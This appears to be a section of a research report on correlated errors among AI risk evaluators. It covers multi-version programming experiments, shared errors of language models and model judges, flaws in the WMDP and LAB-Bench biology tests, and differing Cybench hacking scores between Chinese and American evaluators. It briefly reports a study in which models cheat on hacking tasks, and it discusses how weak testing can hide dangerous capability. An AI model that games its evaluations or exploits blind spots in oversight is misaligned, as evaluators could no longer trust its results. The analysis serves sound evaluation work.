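*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew they must not discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference books.

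Each student received 15 examples with correct answers for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

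The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

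Knight and Leveson found that programs from the two universities shared faults despite the distance between them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. Some faults were misunderstandings of the mathematics. For instance, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its results. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

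Nevertheless, majority voting made the system much more reliable. The average program failed about 700 times per million inputs, while the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about once, so assuming independence would have overstated its reliability by a factor of about 40.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that the programming task was too small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual. Avizienis maintained that with a rigorous process, the programmers would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. The critics also cited a later UCLA study in which they had found very few identical faults.

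In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although they admitted that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. The long UCLA specification also told programmers a good deal about how to write the program, which would have made the programs more alike.

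The reply's strongest evidence came from NASA. A group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed 20 programs written at four universities under a development process close to the one at UCLA, and also found that failures were not independent. This largely settles whether independence is a safe assumption, but not how strong the correlation would be for large professional projects. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

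The students were in some ways like evaluators who start from the same threat analysis. They worked separately, sometimes 3,000 miles apart, but they had the same description of the problem and had learned similar mathematics. The experiment cannot show how often such evaluators overlook the same danger, because writing a program to a fixed specification is a much narrower task than deciding what makes a model dangerous.

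Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They had 23 models, mostly from American companies but including several of Alibaba's Qwen models, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

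Many of the faulty programs had the same bug. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points. Instead, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several coding tools. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

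Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the benefit came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The worst group of three failed on only 419, the same number of inputs on which programs in each language failed together. Voting had removed the individual errors but not the shared ones. However, the experiment covered only one programming task, with a single program for each combination of tool, model and language.

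### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a wider range of questions. It uses language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

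On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random errors would coincide a third of the time, but the errors of two models coincided 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random errors. Errors coincided more often when the models shared a company or an architecture. Accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

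Errors in the answer keys may explain some of this agreement. If the key to a question is wrong, all the models that know the right answer appear to make the same mistake, and the most accurate models do so most often. Kim and colleagues treated the keys as correct, so their method cannot separate these cases from real shared errors. Tempting wrong options would also make models agree more than random guessing would.

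Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a more refined measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

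A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models in both studies are now old, but if that trend has continued, the most capable models would have the least independent errors.

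These experiments concern errors made by models, not by the organisations that evaluate them. Two evaluators can test the same model and make entirely different mistakes about it. The results apply directly to AI risk evaluation only when a language model does part of the evaluator's work, such as grading answers.

### When models grade the answers

WMDP, the original LAB-Bench and Cybench can be graded without a language model. Tests with open answers often need one, as do tests of whether a model has produced restricted content, such as ForesightSafety Bench. If a Chinese evaluator and an American evaluator both use model judges, the judges could make the same errors even when the evaluators ask different questions.

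Kim and colleagues studied judges that decide from their own knowledge which answers are correct. If the judge and the model under test share a misconception, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot recognise a correct answer to a question that it gets wrong.

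In a test of dangerous knowledge, the first error could cause a false alarm about a weak model. The second is more serious because a new model that outperforms its judge on the subject could appear less capable than it is, and two evaluators could both miss the danger if their judges had similar gaps. Giving the judge a correct answer written by an expert should prevent much of this, since the judge then has to compare two answers instead of working out the correct one itself.

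A judge from another company can still be biased. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge open answers to 8,707 difficult questions, again without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from a Meta Llama model, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

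An evaluator might instead use a panel of judges. To measure how much independent evidence a panel provides, researchers use the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

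The composition of the panel makes some difference. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. If every pair of judges had had the lower correlation, the figure would still have been only about 2.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompts and training seeds.

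At a correlation of 0.34, one Chinese judge and one American judge would be worth about 1.5 independent judges. The figure could be higher or lower for dangerous biology or hacking, since none of these panels graded such material. To find out, evaluators could have specialists grade a sample of answers and then check how often the two judges made the same mistakes.

### Measuring correlation where the truth is known

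All of these experiments depended on knowing the right answer, which Knight and Leveson got from a reference program and Kim and colleagues got from answer keys. Counting how often two evaluators agree about a model doesn't show how often they fail together, because they may agree when both are right or when both are wrong. Evaluators with different names and owners may still make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of companies behind a set of models can exaggerate their diversity, and that auditors should measure how the models behave and compare the results with actual failures.

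A high correlation between models' errors can be hard to interpret even when the correct answers are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes later became known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. But when something unexpected happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation reflects how unpredictable events are. Some of the models may also have seen certain outcomes in their training data.

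AI risk evaluators have far fewer cases with a known answer. They would need a set of models known to be dangerous, and both sides would have to test them without knowing this. A small set would not be enough. With 20 such models and the miss rate of 0.2 used earlier, two independent evaluators would miss about one model in common on average, while two with the shared gap would miss about three. But the two with the shared gap would still have a nearly 40% chance of missing two or fewer in common, which would look much like independence.

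Past evaluations cannot easily fill this need, because their records don't identify the most important cases, in which both evaluators missed a dangerous ability. An evaluator that gets a model to break into a realistic system has shown that the model can do so. If the evaluator fails, the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have missed it. Unless someone else discovers the danger, the results for a model that both evaluators missed look the same as those for a safe model.

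In the shared-gap example, out of 100 dangerous models, both evaluators would catch about 75, each would catch about five the other missed, and both would miss about 15. The record would include only the 85 that at least one evaluator caught. Each evaluator would have missed about 6% of the models the other caught, so anyone who assumed their misses were independent would conclude that fewer than one model had escaped both. Finding the other 15 would take evidence from outside the shared test, such as results from a third team using a different method, a real incident, or a model deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability.

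## Audits of the shared biology and chemistry tests

Researchers can find some shared errors by examining the test itself, without needing models known to be dangerous. In such an audit, they look for faulty questions and gaps in coverage, which affect everyone who uses a public test.

Auditors can hide a test's questions and see whether a model still picks the right answers from the options. They can have specialists work through the answer key. They can compare models' scores with those of human experts, after finding out who the experts were. They can also use item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, to find the questions that still distinguish leading models from one another.

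### Shortcuts in WMDP

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) examined whether a model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if its developer removed the subject from its training data. This required a test that an ignorant model would fail, so the paper checked the biology part of WMDP by giving three models only the four answer options for each of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three picked the right option on 405 questions (31.8%). Memorised answers are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's result, because its reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared.

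Some of the shortcuts require no biology at all. Someone who always chose the longest option would score 46%. This matters when an evaluator tries to work out how much a model knows. If a model knows the answers to a proportion k of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, then:

score = k + (1 − k) × g

In the 2025 study by Shanghai AI Lab, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 73.5%. It knew about 65% of the answers if its guesses were right 25% of the time, but only about 51% if they were right 46% of the time. For o4-mini, which scored highest at 87.7%, the estimates are 84% and 77%. Shortcuts therefore inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, at least if the longest option is right about as often on the questions a model doesn't know as on the rest.

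O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a stricter subset of 868. A model they had trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full test and 43.2% on the subset. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that presents each answer separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Models trained without the dangerous material scored at about chance on this version.

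The 405 questions still test some knowledge of biology. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their stronger filter to the training data, accuracy on these questions fell from 73.3% to 49.1%, compared with a drop from 43.2% to 34.7% on the stricter subset. If the 405 questions had tested only test-taking tricks, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. A likely explanation is that in some questions one option is a true statement about biology and the others are false, so a model that knows the subject can pick it out without seeing the question. But a model trained without most of the relevant material still got nearly half of the 405 questions right, so tricks must account for part of the score.

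### What a high or low WMDP score means

Even without the shortcuts, WMDP would separate models poorly. The models in the Shanghai study scored between 71.6% and 87.7% on its biology questions. On BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol, the same models scored between 2.3% and 45.1%. The small Qwen model, which beat the human experts on WMDP by 13 points, scored 8.9% on BioLP-Bench. It scored 19.4% on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about failed experiments, about what random guessing among five options would give. An evaluator with only the WMDP score could easily have raised a false alarm about this model.

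Another problem is that the WMDP developers removed the most sensitive material before release, so a model that knows only the published background could score the same as one that also knows the withheld details. The developers found that two models performed about equally well on public and withheld questions, but those models are now more than two years old. A current model might have learned the background from textbooks without learning the rest, in which case a high score would exaggerate the danger.

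The removal can also hide a danger. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using 24,453 papers that the WMDP developers had collected, including papers behind the test questions. This was a reasonable way to study filtering, but a developer who did the same before releasing a model would have targeted the filter at the knowledge the test measures. A low score would then be good evidence about the topics in WMDP and much weaker evidence about topics WMDP omits.

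A low score can also mislead because WMDP measures what a model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave them to their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so someone who connected such a model to a search engine could restore some of what the filter had removed. The researchers add that this person could also use the search engine directly, which limits how much extra help the model would give.

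The audit by O'Brien and colleagues did not include WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, so the proportion with shortcuts there could be higher or lower. A newer chemistry test, DualChem, complements WMDP but does not replace it. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with the US government's AI centre at NIST. It uses requests where the same answer could serve legitimate research or an attack, and measures whether a model helps and whether it recognises harmful intent. A cautious model could do well on this test even if it knows a great deal of dangerous chemistry.

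### Who the experts were

Evaluators often describe a model as above or below expert level, but the experts differ a good deal between tests. The WMDP expert scores, 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry, each come from only two people. The biology questions span six topics, including virology, the engineering of viruses and the history of biological weapons, and few specialists work on all of them. A team of specialists who each answered questions in their own field might have scored much higher.

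BioLP-Bench has a lower bar for expertise. Its experts had at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience, so when o4-mini outscored them by 6.7 points, it did better than trained laboratory workers but not necessarily leading specialists.

A test's format affects human scores as well as model scores. Experts score 79% on the original, multiple-choice ProtocolQA but 54% on OpenAI's open-answer version. A model scoring 65% would be below expert level on the multiple-choice version and above it on the open-answer one. Anyone comparing a Chinese result with an American one would need to check which version each evaluator used.

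### LAB-Bench without its tools

The table compares human experts with the best model on each of the six parts of LAB-Bench that Shanghai AI Lab ran. The lab ran four of the six without the tools they require.

| Part of LAB-Bench | Skill | Needs tools | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Finding facts in papers | Yes | 70% | 42.7% |
| SuppQA | Finding facts in papers' supplementary files | Yes | 85% | 37.8% |
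| DbQA | Looking up entries in databases | Yes | 75% | 33.5% |
| SeqQA | Working with DNA and protein sequences | Yes | 79% | 62.7% |
| Cloning Scenarios | Planning gene cloning | No | 60% | 45.5% |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing failed experiments | No | 79% | 76.9% |

The models were furthest behind people on the three parts that involve looking something up, where a model without tools has to answer from memory.

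The scores may not even rank the models correctly. On SuppQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.7% and the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.3%. A likely reason is that LAB-Bench lets a model reply that it has insufficient information. Without the supplementary file, that reply is usually accurate but gets no credit, while a guess is sometimes right. An evaluator who took these scores at face value could conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the less dangerous model.

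Cloning Scenarios has a simpler problem. It has only 33 tasks, so each is worth three percentage points, and the best models initially trailed the experts by only about five tasks. Laurent and colleagues, who developed LAB-Bench, report that model scores on this part have since risen above the human level, but they have reservations about how the human scores were obtained.

The lab tested Claude Sonnet 4 on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench only with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may also have affected its conclusion about laboratory troubleshooting. Its early-warning threshold for that skill is an average error rate below 41.3% on the two tests, and the model's was about 45.8%. When the lab tested the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both settings, reasoning raised the ProtocolQA score by 10.2 points and the BioLP-Bench score by 2.3. The same gains would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average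 error rate to about 39.5%, enough to trigger the warning. The gains might not have carried over, but the lab could have checked by rerunning the two tests with reasoning turned on.

### What LABBench2 changes

LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, corrects several of these problems. Laurent and colleagues tested models on it with and without tools such as web search and code execution. Tools greatly helped models find facts in papers, patents and clinical trial records. They helped less with databases, where models often failed to find the right entry or extract the right information.

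The new tasks are also closer to the work of a biologist. In the new version of ProtocolQA, experts insert an error into a longer protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describe the failed result. The model then has to find the error on its own. Some of the protocols are unpublished, which makes it less likely that a model saw the correct version in training. For gene cloning, the model must now design the whole procedure, and software checks the design by simulating it.

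Many of the tasks come in versions that give the model the relevant material in the prompt, provide it as a file, or require the model to find it. Models answer questions about figures and tables less accurately when they have to do more of the searching. GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the file version of the sequence tasks understates its ability because the interface that Laurent and colleagues used did not accept the right file types.

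The number of tasks can also make a benchmark seem more precise than it is. LABBench2 has 400 tasks on DNA and protein sequences, but they come from 20 templates with 20 variants each. A model that fails one variant will probably fail others from the same template. If the correlation between variants were 0.5, the 400 tasks would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. LABBench2's cloning part has only 14 tasks.

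LABBench2 is public, so its tasks could end up in training data. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out hands-on laboratory work, unclear goals and projects that last for weeks. Developers have started to build tests for some of this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. A simulation can test planning and decisions, but not whether a person could do the work by hand.

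### Which questions still tell models apart

A test with a high average score may still contain some useful questions, and IRT can help find them. In its common two-parameter form, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied to AI systems playing video games, each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model has an ability θ. The probability of a right answer is:

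P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination (a) describes how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the question's difficulty. Suppose a is 1 and two models have abilities of 2 and 3. They succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time on an easy question with a difficulty of −2, and 38% and 62% of the time on a hard question with a difficulty of 2.5. Separating the models by two standard errors would take about 760 of the easy questions but about 31 of the hard ones.

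IRT can also help auditors check an answer key. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones do, the key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous, and a specialist should look at it. But IRT assumes that once a model's ability is known, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. It probably fails for the sequence tasks in LABBench2, because variants of the same template are so alike.

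IRT also cannot show whether a question is relevant to danger. A question on an obscure fact about a harmless organism might separate two models very well. Someone still has to judge what each question measures, although tools can help. In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for working out which capabilities each question in a benchmark measures.

The most relevant use of IRT so far is from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined IRT with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, to find out what can be learned from benchmark data about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but some still separate the leading models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world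 risks.

This finding means that an average score can hide the most important progress. If models already succeed at 90% of a test's tasks, and a new model raises the success rate on the remaining tasks from 20% to 60%, the total score rises by only four points. Evaluators in Shanghai and Washington could both dismiss this as a minor improvement. Either could avoid the mistake by reporting the difficult tasks separately. The connection between those tasks and real attacks is still theoretical, so a jump in the score would justify investigation but wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous.

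### How quickly tests wear out

Tests also lose their value in fields other than dangerous biology. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them common in developers' reports. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best model and the fifth-best by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much of it could be due to chance. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is this ratio, and it is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were very highly saturated.

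The categories depend heavily on one assumption. To keep the largest tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root when they estimated the standard error. For WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, this gives about 36. The five best models in the Shanghai study scored between 85.2% and 87.7%, so the index would be about 0.91 (very high) with the square root and about 0.03 (low) with the full number of questions. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice on their own data, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

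Older tests and tests with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Changing from multiple-choice to open answers made no clear difference to saturation. That finding is consistent with the lower scores on LABBench2, since a harder test can start with low scores and still saturate in time.

Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. This is plausible, because models can get better at a task without seeing the test. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private tests saturated half as often as public ones, about a quarter of samples of four would contain two or more saturated tests. The study also did not measure the main benefit of a private test, which is that a high score is less likely to come from memorised answers.

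Saturation is harmless if a test is sound and models have mastered the task. But in a presentation of the study, also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a test with known faults the worst case, because people may think a question about models' abilities is settled when it isn't. They add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulations are especially vulnerable, since officials often cannot update them as quickly as the tests go out of date.

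### Comparing scores with work in a laboratory

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly saturated all the publicly described biology benchmarks, including those that aim to capture practical laboratory skill. The implications for real danger are uncertain because the benchmarks leave out so much of the work. The most direct way to find out is to give people access to a model and see what they can do in a laboratory.

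In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. Both groups worked on tasks that resembled the steps for recovering a virus from its genetic material, and their overall success did not differ significantly. At about the same time, the models in the Shanghai study outscored experts on WMDP, and the best of them scored close to experts on ProtocolQA.

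A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND complicates the interpretation that the tests exaggerated the danger because the hard part of laboratory work is manual skill gained through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a step in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a method for joining them. A person can solve this problem at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

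The original analysis may have underestimated how often people with model access succeeded at the hands-on step. It counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 made the right product, a success rate of 21%. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate may have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29).

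The 29 may have been more capable than the other participants, so 41% could overstate how well the whole group would have done with the right materials. The counts also cover only people with model access, so they alone cannot show whether a model was more useful than the internet. The transcripts show that models from mid-2025 gave wrong advice on important points, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The older models were also much less reliable when participants wrote poor prompts. Benchmark questions are usually clear and complete, so a benchmark can overstate how much a model would help a beginner.

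One of the public tests, LAB-Bench, did point to the problem. On its gene-cloning tasks, which test the skill closest to the step in the reanalysis, the best models in the Shanghai study scored about 15 points below human experts, whereas every model scored above the experts on WMDP. A single trial cannot validate either test, but it suggests that evaluators should give more weight to tests that closely resemble a step an attacker would have to perform. The 2025 result is also weak reassurance about current models, which no longer give some of the bad advice that held participants back.

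### Which errors an evaluator can correct alone

The table sorts these defects by the more likely direction of error and by whether a careful evaluator could correct them without help from the test's developers or other evaluators.

| Defect | More likely error | Can an evaluator correct it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP options that give the answer away | False alarm | Yes, with the 868-question subset or open answers |
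| Sensitive material missing from WMDP | Either | Only with specialists who can write and protect new questions |
| Low score from a model without search | Missed danger | Yes, by testing it with search |
| Expert score from two people | Either | Yes, by recruiting more experts |
| LAB-Bench run without tools or reasoning | Missed danger | Yes, by running it again |
| Multiple-choice answers in ProtocolQA | False alarm | Yes, with open answers |
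| Wrong answer key | Missed danger | Yes, if specialists check the questions |
| Progress on hard tasks hidden by an average | Missed danger | Yes, if enough hard tasks remain |
| No hands-on laboratory work | Either | Only with a costly trial |

An error in the answer key usually makes a model look less capable than it is, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. It could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model had memorised the key. The tests also leave out laboratory work, which can make them overstate or understate the danger depending on the user. A beginner may lack the manual skill to use a model's advice, so a high score can exaggerate the danger. A trained biologist can question a model for hours and try its suggestions at the bench, so the model may be more useful to them than a test of single answers indicates.

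WMDP's shortcuts are therefore more likely to make Chinese and Western evaluators raise the same false alarm than miss the same danger. When evaluators miss dangers with LAB-Bench, it is largely because of how they run it, so one side can make the mistake without the other. Sensitive material and laboratory work are harder to assess, because an evaluator needs specialists, secure facilities or a long trial. If neither side has assessed them, their agreement that a model is safe provides little evidence about those parts of the risk.

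## One hacking test run by Chinese and American evaluators

Many errors in the biology results come from how an evaluator runs a test. Cybench, Stanford's set of 40 hacking exercises, can be used to measure how much this matters, because Chinese and American evaluators have both published scores on it. The one model in both sets of results is R1-0528, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in May 2025. It solved 25.0% of the tasks for Shanghai AI Lab and 35.5% for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The tasks were the same, so the gap must come from luck or from how the two teams ran them.

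### Two set-ups

Shanghai AI Lab ran each task once. The model had hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. It was limited to 30 messages, or 15 rounds of acting and seeing the result, and could submit three answers.

The lab also chose the harder of two available prompts. For one task, the easier prompt states that a whitelist restricts what the user can type and instructs the model to find a way to exploit it. The harder prompt mentions only a file and the address of the target machine.

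CAISI published its score in a summary table in December 2025 and refers readers to its longer DeepSeek report for the method. CAISI must have run the 40 tasks several times, because a single pass can only produce a multiple of 2.5% and the score is 35.5%. It takes at least five complete passes to produce that score (71 successes in 200 attempts). By the same reasoning, CAISI made at least five passes with OpenAI's GPT-5, four with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three with the original R1.

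CAISI limits the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that its agents can read and write. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) allowed 1 million tokens, by a weighted count, on a hacking test newer than Cybench. Its limit for Cybench may have been different.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports that CAISI runs its tests in Inspect, which the Shanghai team also used. But the Shanghai team reached R1-0528 through a vendor's online service, while CAISI has more recently downloaded Chinese models and run them on its own servers. If CAISI already did this in 2025, the model's settings may also have differed between the two teams' tests.

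### How much of the gap could be luck

For one pass over 40 tasks at a success rate of 25%, the standard error is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points

For five passes at 35.5%, the standard error is about 3.4 points. Combining the two standard errors gives about 7.6 points for the difference between the scores. The scores differ by 10.5 points, and luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

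This calculation exaggerates the role of luck because it treats every task as equally hard. A model will solve some tasks almost every time and others never, so its total varies less between runs than the formula implies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) provides a more direct estimate. The team at the American security company dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty under three different prompts. When a model did not cheat under either of two prompts, its result on a task still differed between them 18.9% of the time. If that rate applied to all 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the Shanghai and CAISI scores would be about 5.3 points, and luck would produce a gap this large about one time in 20.

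Luck is therefore a possible but not very likely explanation. CAISI may already have the data to settle the question. Its later review of old Cybench runs covered versions of o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ, all of which the Shanghai team also tested. If CAISI published those scores, readers could compare the two teams' results on five models instead of one. A similar gap on all five would be very hard to attribute to luck.

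### Signs of weak elicitation

The most obvious possible cause is the limit of 15 rounds. In the dreadnode experiment, where a model could take up to 1,000 steps, the average attempt ran to about 111 messages, nearly four times what the Shanghai team allowed. In its own study, the Shanghai team gave models more room to show what they could do on GAIA, a test of general skills such as web research and handling files, than on the hacking test. On GAIA, it allowed each model 75 messages and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

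Shanghai AI Lab reports that weak models often ran out of rounds, and that strong ones such as o4-mini did so on harder tasks. It describes this as a disoriented style of problem-solving and concludes that those tasks were beyond the models. But a model making steady progress after 15 rounds gets the same zero as one that is lost. The lab could have told them apart by letting a sample of these runs continue.

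The limit on submissions probably mattered less. Of the 90 successes across all the lab's runs, 83 came on the first submission. The lab takes this as a sign that models rarely correct their own mistakes. That may be true, but a model with only 15 rounds also has little time to look for them.

When Kouremetis and colleagues ran R1-0528 on dreadnode's selection of 23 tasks, it solved none under one prompt and one under each of the other two. CAISI's 35.5% corresponds to about 14 of 40 tasks, only 17 of which lie outside dreadnode's selection. If the model had performed equally well on the shared tasks in both tests, it would have had to solve about 13 of those 17 in a typical CAISI run. It is more likely that dreadnode's set-up suited the model badly. The company used one agent configuration for all 22 models and stopped each attempt after 30 minutes, which may have been too short for a slow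 reasoning model, although more time does not guarantee a better result. Someone who saw only dreadnode's results would conclude that R1-0528 was almost useless to a hacker.

CAISI's Cybench score of 35.5% for R1-0528 is higher than the Shanghai team's, but it could also understate the model's ability. METR, an independent American evaluator, spent about a working day adapting its own set-up to each of several Chinese models and gave R1-0528 up to 8 million tokens per run on a different set of tasks, yet still described its elicitation as limited. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, CAISI says its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

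### Concordia's best score and GPT-5

A larger discrepancy appears in Concordia AI's monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025. The best Cybench score among the models Concordia tracked had risen from 25.0% to 40.0% in a year, while CAISI's score for GPT-5 was 73.5%.

These figures conflict only if Concordia tested GPT-5 on Cybench. It very probably did, since its biology results include GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and it rates OpenAI's GPT family on cyber risk. In that case, GPT-5 solved at most 40% of the tasks in Concordia's test, at least 33.5 percentage points less than in CAISI's. Even if Concordia ran each task only once, the gap is about four standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

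Some of the difference could come from access. When CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, it tested American models with the developers' system-level safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on. If CAISI had a similar arrangement for GPT-5, an equally careful Chinese evaluator using the public version could still have got a lower score.

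The two studies also differ sharply on how Chinese and American models compare. In the Shanghai study, R1-0528 had the highest Cybench score of any model, one task ahead of o4-mini and two Claude models. In CAISI's table, GPT-5 leads the best Chinese models by 33.5 points. Most of this contrast comes from which models each team tested. GPT-5 did not exist when the Shanghai team finished testing in July 2025, and the team ran Claude Sonnet 4 only with its reasoning turned off.

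National interest is another possible source of bias. When NIST announced the DeepSeek evaluation, it quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that American AI dominates. An evaluator with a reason to support that message might put less effort into testing Chinese models. The one direct comparison gives no sign of this, because the American team got the higher score from the Chinese model.

### The same warning line under two set-ups

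Shanghai AI Lab calculates a Cybench safety score by subtracting a model's success rate from one. It proposed an early warning for any model that scores below 0.6, which on a single pass means solving at least 17 of the 40 tasks. R1-0528 solved 10, for a safety score of 0.75, and no other model in the study came closer to the warning threshold.

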